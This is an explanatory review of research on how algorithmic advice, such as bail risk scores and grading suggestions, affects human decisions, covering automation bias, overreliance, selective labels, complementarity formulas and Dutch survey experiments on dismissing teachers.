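# Algorithmic Advice and Human Judgement in Public and Professional Decisions

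## What algorithmic advice is and how its effect on decisions is measured

Algorithmic advice is a score, ranking, recommendation or suggestion with supporting arguments that a computer system gives to a person who makes the final decision. Judges get it when they set bail, caseworkers when they screen reports of child neglect, and doctors when they read scans. Economists, psychologists, lawyers, physicians and scholars of public administration have studied how such advice changes decisions, often using different terms for the same thing. This section uses a bail hearing to define the terms.

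In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge chooses between a signature bond and cash bail at an arrested person's first court appearance. A signature bond requires a signed promise to return to court but no payment, while cash bail requires a deposit before release. In some cases the judge also has a printout from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk tool that US courts use. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), the printout gives three scores: the risk of missing a court date and the risk of new criminal activity, each from 1 to 6, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent crime. The scores are based on the arrestee's age and criminal history and do not use race or gender. A separate formula combines the scores with local considerations to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail.

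The judge may accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. This authority to depart from the advice is called *discretion*. The judge also has information that never goes into the PSA, including a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes what the defence lawyer knows about the arrestee's job, family and years in the county. Facts like these, which are available to the decision-maker but missing from the algorithm's inputs, are called *private information*.

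### Forms of advice, and why a person decides

A score estimates how likely an outcome is. To turn it into a recommendation about what to do, someone has to pick a threshold, for example by deciding whether a 35% chance of reoffending counts as high. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, calls this choice normative rather than empirical. A lower threshold misses fewer people who will reoffend but flags more who won't. Two counties could therefore use identical scores and agree on every fact, but set different thresholds and give their judges opposite recommendations.

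A ranking puts cases in order without showing how risky each one is. An inspector might get a list of benefit claims sorted by suspicion and open the top twenty. Language models can also give written suggestions with reasons. An agent, which is a language model that carries out steps on its own, such as searching case files, can gather the material for those reasons too. A language model can also read the police officer's account, which gives it some of the information that only the human decision-maker used to have. Most court tools are much simpler. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, most risk instruments now in use rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning, and the PSA's weights seem to come from an ordinary regression, rounded to whole numbers so that staff can add them up.

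Imai and colleagues mention preserving human agency and accountability as a reason not to let the formula decide. The law can also require a person to be involved. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) gives another reason, that people hope the human decision-maker will catch the algorithm's biases. Whether people can do so is an empirical question, and it depends on how they respond to the advice.

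### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Whether the PSA "works" can mean at least three things, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi organize their review around these distinctions. *Predictive validity* is how well the algorithm predicts the outcome. The *AI-versus-human* question is whether it predicts better than an unaided judge. The *AI-plus-human* question is how decisions change when a judge receives the prediction as advice and keeps the final say.

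In their notation, $Y$ is the outcome, such as a missed court date. The algorithm's prediction, $\hat{Y}_M = f(X)$, is based on recorded facts $X$. The judge's prediction is $\hat{Y}_H = g(X, U, \varepsilon)$, where $U$ is private information and $\varepsilon$ is noise such as fatigue or the arrestee's demeanour. Predictive validity compares $\hat{Y}_M$ with $Y$. The AI-versus-human comparison tests whether $\hat{Y}_M$ or $\hat{Y}_H$ is closer to $Y$. The AI-plus-human comparison is between the judge's decision without advice, $D_H$, and the decision with it, $D_{H+M}$, both of which depend on more than predictions.

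Studies of validity usually report the area under the curve, or AUC. For a tool that predicts missed court dates, this is the chance that a randomly chosen arrestee who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not, with ties counting half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1; pretrial tools got between 0.64 and 0.73 in one review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite. The share of correct predictions would be a poor substitute, because if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a tool that predicts "no" for everyone is right more than 95% of the time without helping to identify who will reoffend.

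The separate accuracy rates of a judge and an algorithm are not enough to predict how accurate the judge will be with the algorithm's advice. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a judge alone would get 70 of 100 cases right and the algorithm 75. Both are right in 60 cases and both are wrong in 15. They disagree in the other 25, and the algorithm is right in 15 of these and the judge in 10. Now suppose the judge sees the advice and reconsiders only the cases where they disagree. A judge who ignores the advice still gets 70 right, and one who always follows it gets 75. A judge who follows it only where the algorithm is right gets 85, and one who follows it only where the algorithm is wrong gets 60.

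An algorithm that is less accurate than the judge overall can still improve the judge's decisions if it is right in some cases where the judge is wrong and the judge can tell which cases those are.

### Names for what people do with advice

An *override* is a final decision that differs from the algorithm's recommendation, such as a judge ordering a signature bond when the algorithm recommended cash bail. Overrides can be good or bad, so a high override rate is not by itself a sign of trouble.

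*Overreliance* means following advice that is wrong, as when a judge follows a recommendation to impose cash bail on an arrestee who would have returned to court without it. *Underreliance* means rejecting advice that is right, as when a judge releases someone against the recommendation and that person does not return to court. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the two concepts to Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote in 1997 of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. Advice is usually judged right or wrong by the outcome, so a judge who follows a recommendation that is sensible on the facts available but turns out wrong counts as overreliant, perhaps unfairly.

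Reliance is also different from trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as an attitude, which researchers mostly measure by asking people, and reliance as behaviour, which they can observe. A caseworker may distrust a system and follow its advice anyway because the office expects it. The rate of agreement with advice is also weak evidence of reliance, because people often agree with advice that matches what they would have done anyway.

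The cleaner method is to record a decision before the advice arrives and another one after. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out four outcomes for the cases where the first decision and the advice differ in correctness:

| First decision | Advice | Person keeps first decision | Person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance (underreliance) | Correct reliance on AI |

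Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential design like this. Courts rarely work that way. A judge who has the printout from the start leaves no record of what they would have decided without it, so researchers have to infer overreliance in court by comparing groups of cases.

These words describe behaviour but not its causes. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can mislead managers about the causes and lead them to choose more training when training would not address all of them. Three further terms are more specific about causes.

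*Automation bias* is deferring to an automated aid despite contrary evidence, or failing to look for such evidence because the aid has supplied an answer, as when a judge sees a low risk score and never reads the police officer's account. *Selective adherence* is following advice more often when it matches a stereotype or belief the decision-maker holds, as when a caseworker accepts a fraud warning about an immigrant family but questions the same warning about a native-born one. *Algorithm aversion* is giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm, as when a manager discounts a software forecast that he would have found persuasive from a colleague.

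The remaining two terms describe how well a person does with advice. *Augmentation* means that the person does better with advice than alone. In the invented example, the judge who went from 70 to 75 by always following the algorithm was augmented. *Synergy* means that the person with advice does better than both the person alone and the algorithm alone, which in that example requires 76 or more. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) draw this distinction in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* and point out that augmentation is a sensible test where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. Where they don't, anyone who falls short of synergy could have done at least as well by using the better of the two alone. Most experiments cannot test for synergy because they never measure the algorithm by itself. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers' newer synthesis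 of work on generative AI, only 171 of 1,955 comparisons included that measurement.

### Where the idea of automation bias came from

Research on automation bias began in the 1990s with flight simulator studies. As computers that plotted routes and diagnosed faults became more common in cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used simulated flights to test how pilots of such aircraft responded when the automation failed. They counted omission errors, in which a pilot missed a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, in which a pilot followed a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite contrary readings.

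In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the same decade, Skitka describes an experiment that isolates the effect. Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer, using a joystick to keep a target centred while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid missed 6 of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on 6 others. The students who had it knew that it could fail and that the gauges could not. On average, they missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, against 0.18 for students with no aid, and obeyed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. But they also responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the others, which shows that automation bias and augmentation can occur in the same people at the same time.

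Skitka then used written scenarios. In one, sixty-one students imagined themselves as shift supervisors at a nuclear plant where the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether the reactor was overheating. The students read how reliable each source was, and they showed no overall preference for the computer. Scenarios about an aeroplane and a car gave the same result. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check for contrary information, and that they use it when they can see it. If that is right, a judge with the police account on the bench is less likely to make such an error than a caseworker who would have to open another system to find contrary information.

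Whether a study finds automation bias can also depend on what the study compares. Skitka compared people who had an aid with people who had none. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared algorithmic advice with the same advice from a human expert, and showed participants contrary evidence in both conditions. Someone who defers to any adviser would look biased in the first comparison but not in the second.

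### Missing outcomes and other aims

All of this assumes that we can tell which decisions were right, and often we can't. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, use bail as an example. We learn whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge releases them, because a defendant kept in jail has no chance to fail to appear.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants with similar records, and 16 of the 80, a fifth, miss court. The judge may have jailed the other 20 because of something in the police account, in which case far more than a fifth of them might have missed court if released. Applying the one-fifth rate to them would then make an algorithm that would have released them look safer than it is.

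There are ways around this. Where a court assigns cases to judges at random, lenient judges release some of the sort of people whom strict judges hold, and their behaviour helps fill the gap. Another way is to randomise whether the judge sees the advice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, prove that this reveals the *difference* in error rates between judges with and without advice, even though neither error rate is knowable. The reason is neat. A judge's errors are the people released who miss court, plus the people held who would have returned. The latter number equals everyone who would return if released, call it $N$, minus those who were released and did return. Suppose that out of 1,000 cases without advice, 200 released people miss court and 550 return, while out of 1,000 with advice the figures are 180 and 560. The errors are

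$$200 + (N - 550) \quad \text{and} \quad 180 + (N - 560).$$

Nobody knows $N$, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance, so it cancels out and the advice prevents 30 errors. This holds only if the advice affects behaviour solely through the decision. It would fail if judges told arrestees their scores and the arrestees acted differently as a result. For the algorithm acting alone, this method gives only upper and lower bounds, because the algorithm would release some people whom no judge in the trial released.

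The PSA predicts missed court dates and new crime, but a sentencing judge may also care about deterrence or fair punishment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem: a decision that looks like a bad prediction may rest on a good prediction but serve another goal. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, reduced the problem by studying bail in a place where the law requires judges to consider only flight and rearrest. Some of the problem remains even there, because a strict judge and a lenient one can agree on the risk but disagree about which error is worse.

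### What each kind of evidence can show

Survey experiments give participants a written case and vary the advice at random, so any difference in the answers is due to the advice. They are cheap enough to repeat with thousands of people, and the researcher can make the advice wrong on purpose, which no court would allow. But the participants' decisions have no real consequences, and they read a short file of relevant facts instead of the many reports and arguments a judge receives. Participants are also seldom professionals; 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices.

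Field trials randomise advice in real cases. In Dane County, the judge received a printout of the algorithm's advice if the case number ended in an even digit. Such trials measure the effect of advice on real decisions, and they provide the strongest evidence on how humans decide with AI advice. But each trial covers one tool in one place and reveals little about why judges decided as they did. If the same judge handles cases with and without advice, habits learned from the printout may carry over to the cases without it, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

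Administrative records cover far more decisions over a period of years, and they show how often people override the advice and whether that changes as they get used to it. The main problems with these records are selective labels and omitted payoffs. Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead, because an agency that introduces an algorithm often changes its rules or staffing around the same time.

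Interviews and case reports can reveal things that no dataset records, such as an office where every override needs a supervisor's signature, or a caseworker who adjusts the data she enters to get the score she wants. They can't show how common these things are or how they affect outcomes, and people's accounts of their own decisions are not always reliable. Judges say they weigh charges, criminal history, employment and local ties when they set bail, but in one study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, judges appeared to follow almost only the prosecutor's recommendation.

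## When a person and an algorithm can decide better together

An algorithm gives two defendants with the same recorded facts the same score, but a judge might treat them differently because one hearing is on Monday morning and the other is late on Friday. The judge might also have relevant information that isn't in the record, such as that one defendant has just lost the car he would have driven to court. Letting the judge overrule the algorithm reduces errors only if, in the cases where they disagree, such information prevents more errors than fatigue and other sources of noise cause.

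People also depart from advice because they have aims that the advice does not cover, such as deterrence. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues point out in *Bridging the gap* that public policy goals often result from political compromise and are hard to turn into one outcome for a model to predict.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, separate disagreement about risk from disagreement about how much risk to accept. If a judge releases 80% of defendants and the algorithm's cutoff would release 70%, the researchers move the cutoff until the algorithm would also release 80%, then compare how many people in each released group miss court or get rearrested. A judge who differs from the algorithm only in being more lenient will match its results. A judge with useful private information will do better, and one who adds noise will do worse.

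### Counting the disagreements

Once the aim is settled, the rest is counting. Take a yes-or-no decision, and assume that the person keeps any answer on which they and the algorithm agree. Let $a$ be the number of cases that only the algorithm would get right, and $h$ the number that only the person would get right. The person follows the advice in a share $f$ of the $a$ cases and overrides it in a share $o$ of the $h$ cases. Then

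$$\text{gain over the algorithm} = h \cdot o - a(1-f)$$

$$\text{gain over the unaided person} = a \cdot f - h(1-o)$$

Suppose that out of 1,000 cases the person and the algorithm are both right in 600, only the algorithm is right in 200, only the person in 100, and neither in 100. The algorithm alone is right in 800 cases and the person alone in 700. The last column of the table swaps $a$ and $h$, so that the person is the better of the two.

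| What the person does when they disagree | $f$ | $o$ | Score if the algorithm is better | Score if the person is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all advice | 0 | 1 | 700 | 800 |
| Follows all advice | 1 | 0 | 800 | 700 |
| Follows 90% of advice, good or bad | 0.9 | 0.1 | 790 | 710 |
| Follows 90% of right advice, overrides 30% of wrong advice | 0.9 | 0.3 | 810 | 750 |
| Always picks the right side | 1 | 1 | 900 | 900 |

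A person who follows 90% of an algorithm's advice, regardless of its quality, gains 90 correct decisions when the algorithm is better and loses 90 when the person is better. Someone who is equally likely to follow right and wrong advice always scores between what they and the algorithm would score alone, so they can never beat the better of the two.

Rearranging the first formula gives the condition for beating the algorithm:

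$$\frac{o}{1-f} > \frac{a}{h}$$

With $a = 200$ and $h = 100$, the person has to be more than twice as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. The person who scored 810 was three times as likely. This threshold becomes harder to meet as algorithms improve. If the algorithm were right in 950 cases, with $a = 270$ and $h = 20$, the same person would have to be more than thirteen times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice.

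The assumption about agreement can fail. A language model's written reasons might include a fact that shows the shared answer is wrong, and the formula leaves out any gain from correcting it.

### How much the errors overlap

If the person is right in 700 of 1,000 cases and the algorithm in 800, $h$, the number of cases that only the person gets right, could be anything from 0 to 200. If $h$ is 0, the algorithm is right whenever the person is, so the person cannot do better than the algorithm, however well they use its advice. If the person's and the algorithm's errors were independent, $h$ would be 140.

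Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what happens when people don't know how good the AI is and want a rule that is sure to beat their own judgement. Such a rule exists if the AI's forecasts have some minimum relation to the truth and its errors do not correlate positively with the person's. The person starts from their own estimate and moves a little towards whatever part of the AI's forecast they could not have predicted from it. When errors do correlate positively, the rule exists only if

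$$\gamma < \delta \, \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H \mid \theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H)}$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest covariance the person is willing to assume between the AI's forecast and the truth, and $\gamma$ is the largest covariance between the AI's errors and the person's. The fraction is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is error. When the two share more errors, the AI's forecasts must be better, or the person's worse, for the condition to hold.

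Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the human and model errors had a correlation of 0.96. The model's squared error was 0.451, lower than the humans' 0.514. But rescaling the human forecasts to fit the outcomes lowered their error to 0.154, and adding the model's forecasts left it at 0.154. For predictions about 43 social science experiments, the correlation was only 0.22, and combining the human and model forecasts did slightly better than rescaling the human forecasts alone. Prompts that asked the model to think differently from people turned the correlation negative in one of 12 attempts.

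Some of this correlation is probably unavoidable. When something happens that nobody could have foreseen, every forecaster errs in the same direction.

Errors also overlap because people and algorithms look at the same evidence. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both do, it rises to 83.1%, provided they rely on separate evidence. But if both read the same X-ray in the same way, the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who took the agreement as independent confirmation would greatly overestimate the chance of disease.

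Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect. They show that, for squared error and some similar measures, the benefit of advice equals the value of the new information in it minus the loss from misusing it. In their model, a person who double-counts shared evidence still benefits from advice when the overlap is small. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse and a stronger one improves them. With high overlap, the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone as the AI improves. At every level of overlap, a good enough AI does better by itself, unless people get better at using it.

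They expect the overlap in a given field to stay about the same as AI improves, as long as the AI draws on the same sources. A court tool that started to read police accounts would break that condition, because it would be using evidence that judges already have.

### Measuring whether people can tell good advice from bad

Researchers can measure $f$ and $o$ directly by recording a decision before and after the advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) calls $f$ relative AI reliance and $o$ relative self-reliance.

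*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. With one kind of assistance, people adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Using these measured rates in the example above ($f = 0.77$ and $o = 0.39$) gives a score of 793, just short of the algorithm's 800. The comparison is loose because these were not yes-or-no questions. Spotting bad advice was often not enough, since only 28.9% of people who rejected a wrong suggestion got the answer right.

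The overall rate at which people follow advice is a limited guide to how well they decide. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ten decisions with an AI that is right in seven. A person who accepts seven of its ten recommendations can get from four to ten decisions right, depending on which seven they accept. But anyone who accepts fewer than 40% of the recommendations from an AI that is right 70% of the time is certain to do worse than the AI. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the threshold is 80%.

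Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, start from two findings that seem to conflict. In many experiments, people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow the advice too little. But most of their errors come from following wrong advice, which suggests that they follow it too much. Both findings can hold at once, as they do for the person who scored 790. That person followed wrong advice in 90 cases and rejected right advice in only 20, yet would have scored 10 more by following all of it.

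They solve this by splitting the loss in two. They work out the best score a rational person could get by choosing between the two answers, using everything known about each case. Then they work out the best score for someone who follows the AI as often as the real participant did but chooses those cases as well as the information allows. The difference between these scores is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The rest of the loss is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

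Suppose the files in the example contain enough information to settle every disagreement, so that the best possible score is 900. The person who scored 790 followed the advice in 270 of 300 disagreements and overrode it in the other 30. Someone who also overrode it 30 times, but only when the algorithm was wrong, would have scored 830. So the person lost 70 points by following the advice too often and 40 by overriding it in the wrong cases. Real files rarely contain enough to settle every disagreement, and the hard part of the method is estimating how much they can settle. If each case is unique, as written documents are, a researcher can easily overestimate how well a rational person would have done.

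Guo and colleagues reanalysed earlier experiments. In one, on spotting fake hotel reviews, they found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational person would have gained little by consulting both. The experiment therefore had almost no chance of finding synergy. In another, on law school admission questions, the AI was about as accurate as the participants. They followed it more often than was ideal, but this did little harm. Most of their lost accuracy came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling them to trust the AI less would have barely helped.

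### Weight of advice and anchoring

Many experiments ask for a number instead of a yes or no. The usual measure is then the *weight of advice*:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A caseworker who puts a family's risk at 40%, sees a score of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

People usually move less than halfway towards the advice they receive. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, who moved 32% of the way towards advisers described as poor, 37% towards neutral ones and 48% towards good ones. People do not seem to give algorithms less weight across the board. In most of the experiments with lay people in *Algorithm appreciation*, by Logg, Minson and Moore, participants gave advice more weight when it was labelled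 as coming from an algorithm than from a person. Professionals may be different. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises a comparison from the same research in which 70 national security professionals relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and heavily discounted all advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found weights of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert.

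Whether a weight of 0.4 on the advice is too low depends on how accurate the two estimates are. Suppose a person's errors have a standard deviation of 20 points and the algorithm's 10, with no bias and no correlation. The best fixed weight on the advice is $20^2/(20^2 + 10^2) = 0.8$, which reduces the standard deviation to about 9. A weight of 0.4 gives nearly 13, better than the person alone but worse than the algorithm alone. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is 1, and the person's own estimate adds nothing.

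Giving an algorithm's advice the same weight every time is rarely the best approach, because a person's private information is valuable in some cases and not in others. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to use the same weight throughout, so they followed the algorithm too closely when they knew something useful and not closely enough when they didn't. This raised their prediction error by between 20% and 61%.

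*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to the number one starts from. A judge who sees the score first may adjust too little from it. But a participant who has to write down an estimate first may cling to that instead, a drawback that Schoeffer and colleagues see in before-and-after designs. Weight of advice could therefore understate the influence of a score that sits on the first page of a file. The order may not have a large effect. In one of the experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, some participants predicted rearrest before seeing the AI's recommendation and others saw it from the start, and the original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy.

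### Letting a rule do the combining

An agency could record a caseworker's judgement before showing them the algorithm's score, then combine the two with a formula fitted to past cases instead of leaving that step to the caseworker. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) report good evidence that a person and an algorithm can do better together than either alone when a statistical rule combines their independent judgements. When people do the combining themselves, the result is on average worse than the better of the two alone, perhaps partly because people in most experiments aren't told how their decisions turned out.

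For a yes-or-no decision, the rule needs some clue about who is right. Suppose that, among the 300 disagreements in the example, only the algorithm is right in 180 cases and only the person in 20 when the defendant's record is complete. When the record has gaps, only the algorithm is right in 20 cases and only the person in 80. A rule that follows the algorithm when the record is complete and the person when it has gaps decides 860 cases correctly.

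*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) reports two results by Donahue and colleagues on when combining human and algorithmic judgement cannot help. There is no gain if each party's error rate is the same for every kind of case, or if one party does at least as well as the other on every kind. These results apply when the combined loss is a weighted average of each party's own loss. Averaging numerical estimates can still help because errors in opposite directions cancel, as in the example where the error fell from 10 to 9.

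A rule has drawbacks too. It removes the person's final say, which the law may require. Fitting it requires outcomes for past cases, many of which are missing because of selective labels. It also uses only the recorded judgement, so it can't distinguish a judge who knows about the lost car from one with a vague hunch. A person can in principle give the lost car its proper weight, but people often don't. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, whose abstract is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), radiologists gave the AI too little weight and ignored its overlap with what they already knew. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give each case to either the radiologist or the AI.

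### Why advice moves people

None of this explains why people change their decisions when they receive advice. The obvious explanation is that the advice gives them new information, but it might also save them work, protect them from blame, or confirm what they already thought. Each explanation has different implications for when advice should have more influence.

| Explanation | When advice should have more influence | A way to test it |
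|---|---|---|
| It informs | When it is more accurate or rests on facts the person lacks | Give people the underlying facts first; the advice should then matter less |
| It saves effort | When checking is slow or the caseload is heavy | Log which documents people open with and without advice |
| It gives cover against blame | When others can see the advice and mistakes bring criticism | Show the same advice to the decision-maker only |
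| It confirms a belief | When it matches what the person already thought | Change the group a defendant belongs to and nothing else |

It is hard to tell from decisions alone whether people follow an algorithm because it informs them or because it saves them effort. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites a finding that people rely on algorithms more when the algorithm is better than they are, which fits the first explanation, and when they have to decide quickly, which fits the second. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) notes that people may use AI to perform better or as a lazy shortcut. Skipping a check can also be sensible when the check would be more trouble than the errors it would catch. In Yang's model in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (2025), a person decides whether a closer review is worthwhile, and the advice mainly serves to tip that decision. If a caseworker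 opens fewer files after a low score, we still need to know how often the unopened files would have changed the decision.

The best way to test whether judges use a recommendation as cover from blame is to change the recommendation while keeping the information the same. Two defendants just on either side of a cutoff have almost the same risk, so a judge who can see their exact scores learns almost nothing more from seeing "release" recommended for one and "detain" for the other. If the judge treats them very differently, information is a poor explanation and cover is a better one. Bail records from Kentucky give some support to cover, but a busy judge who reads only the recommendation would also treat the two defendants differently. Hiding the recommendation from everyone except the judge would help distinguish these explanations, because the judge would lose the cover but could still use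 the recommendation as a shortcut.

Confirmation is the easiest to mistake for bias. A caseworker who doubts a surprising score may be reasoning well, because a surprising score from a tool of unknown quality is more likely to be a mistake. A researcher can rule out this explanation by changing only the nationality in the file, provided nationality has no bearing on the outcome. If it does, a difference in how often caseworkers follow the advice could still reflect ordinary inference, and the researcher has to show that the difference is larger than the facts justify.

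## Survey experiments on decisions about teachers, students and defendants

In a survey experiment in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people which of three teachers should lose her job. In some files, they gave one teacher a Moroccan surname instead of a Dutch one. They also varied whether participants believed a score in the file came from an algorithm or human experts.

### Which teacher to let go

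Participants imagined sitting on the board of a Dutch secondary school. Three teachers had finished a trial year, and the school could keep only two. For each teacher, a table showed a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. Half the participants read that a machine learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

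The scores and the evaluations always conflicted. One teacher scored 4 and the others 6 and 8, but the negative evaluation went to one of the two higher scorers. Participants counted as following the advice if they dismissed the teacher who scored 4. The researchers modelled the case on Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score despite her good reputation. They chose a school board because Dutch boards include parents and other volunteers, so ordinary citizens could face such a decision.

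In Study 1, with 605 citizens in February 2020, 11.5% followed the algorithm and 11.9% followed the experts. About four in five chose to dismiss the teacher with the worst written evaluation. In Study 2, with 904 citizens a month later, 10.8% followed the algorithm and 9.5% followed the experts. Across both studies combined, the odds of following the algorithm were 1.07 times the odds of following the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.77 to 1.48. If 10.5% of people follow experts, the interval is consistent with about 8% to 15% following an algorithm. A large preference for algorithms is unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

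Study 3 repeated the task with 1,345 civil servants in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. This time 4.8% followed the algorithm and 8.6% followed the experts, an odds ratio of 0.54. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute the gap mainly to the scandal. They note that the gap was smaller (6.9% against 8.8%) and not statistically significant among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms. But only about 40 people in that group followed the score, too few to tell whether the gap was zero or as large as in the full sample. Civil servants may also have been warier of algorithms than other citizens before the scandal, and nobody had tested them then.

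### The surname

In Studies 2 and 3, the teacher with the lowest score had a Dutch surname in half of the files and the surname El Amrani, common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, in the other half. The table shows how many participants of Dutch descent let her go, calculated from the published percentages.

| Study and source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2, algorithm | 10.6% (23 of 216) | 11.6% (22 of 189) |
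| Study 2, experts | 6.2% (12 of 193) | 12.9% (25 of 194) |
| Study 3, algorithm | 5.9% (18 of 303) | 2.7% (8 of 292) |
| Study 3, experts | 10.7% (32 of 300) | 7.1% (22 of 308) |

In Study 2, 12.3% of participants let go of the teacher with the Moroccan surname and 8.6% let go of the teacher with the Dutch surname, combining those who received algorithmic advice with those who received human advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc interpret this as selective adherence. They found no significant difference between the two sources of advice, so they conclude that selective adherence occurs with both.

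The evidence for this is weak. The result is significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction. The researchers had registered that prediction in advance, so the test is legitimate, but the ordinary two-sided test gives p = 0.083. Study 3 found a difference in the opposite direction. When the two studies are combined, 7.8% of participants let go the teacher with the Moroccan surname and 8.4% let go the teacher with the Dutch surname.

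It is also unclear whether the Study 2 result has anything to do with algorithms. The gap was 6.7 points among people who thought the score came from experts, but only 1.0 point among those who thought it came from an algorithm. The difference between those gaps was not significant either (p = 0.147), so we can't conclude that algorithms reduce the bias. But the claim that the bias carries over to algorithms depends on a comparison that the researchers describe as underpowered.

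I think the design has a more basic problem that more participants would not fix. Only the lowest-scoring teacher ever had the Moroccan surname. The design therefore can't distinguish participants who wanted to let El Amrani go regardless of her score from those who trusted a low score more because it was hers. To separate selective adherence from plain discrimination, some files would need to give El Amrani a high score or no score.

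The researchers consider whether the civil servants treated El Amrani better because of professional training, a wish to look unprejudiced, or real learning from the scandal, and they favour the last explanation. The wish to look unprejudiced is hard to dismiss, because a government-owned research programme sent the survey and respondents who wanted to appear careful would give the same answers as those who had become more careful.

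### What "no automation bias" means here

The three studies show that people in this task deferred to an algorithm no more than to consultants. They can't show how much the score changed people's decisions, because none of them had a group that saw no score. If 2% of participants would have let that teacher go based on the written evaluations alone, the score changed the decision of about 9 in every 100 citizens, whichever source they believed it came from. If 10% would have, the score had almost no effect.

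The contrary evidence was also in the same table as the score, so participants did not have to search for it. The low rates of adherence therefore fit Skitka's view that people err because they fail to check, but we can infer little from them about a caseworker who would have to open a second file to find such evidence.

The task also had no right answer. Someone who believed the claim of 95% accuracy could reasonably have followed the score rather than one paragraph from a personnel officer. If the claim had been true, many of the participants who overrode the score would have relied on it too little.

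### Grades from a colleague or an algorithm

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers graded a student's exercise that did have a right grade. The exercise came with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 and a list marking each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair grade by little more than counting. The suggestion was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair grade was 8, and too lenient in the other, where one answer was correct and the fair grade was 2. Teachers read that the suggestion came from either a colleague or an algorithmic grading system, and then gave their own grade.

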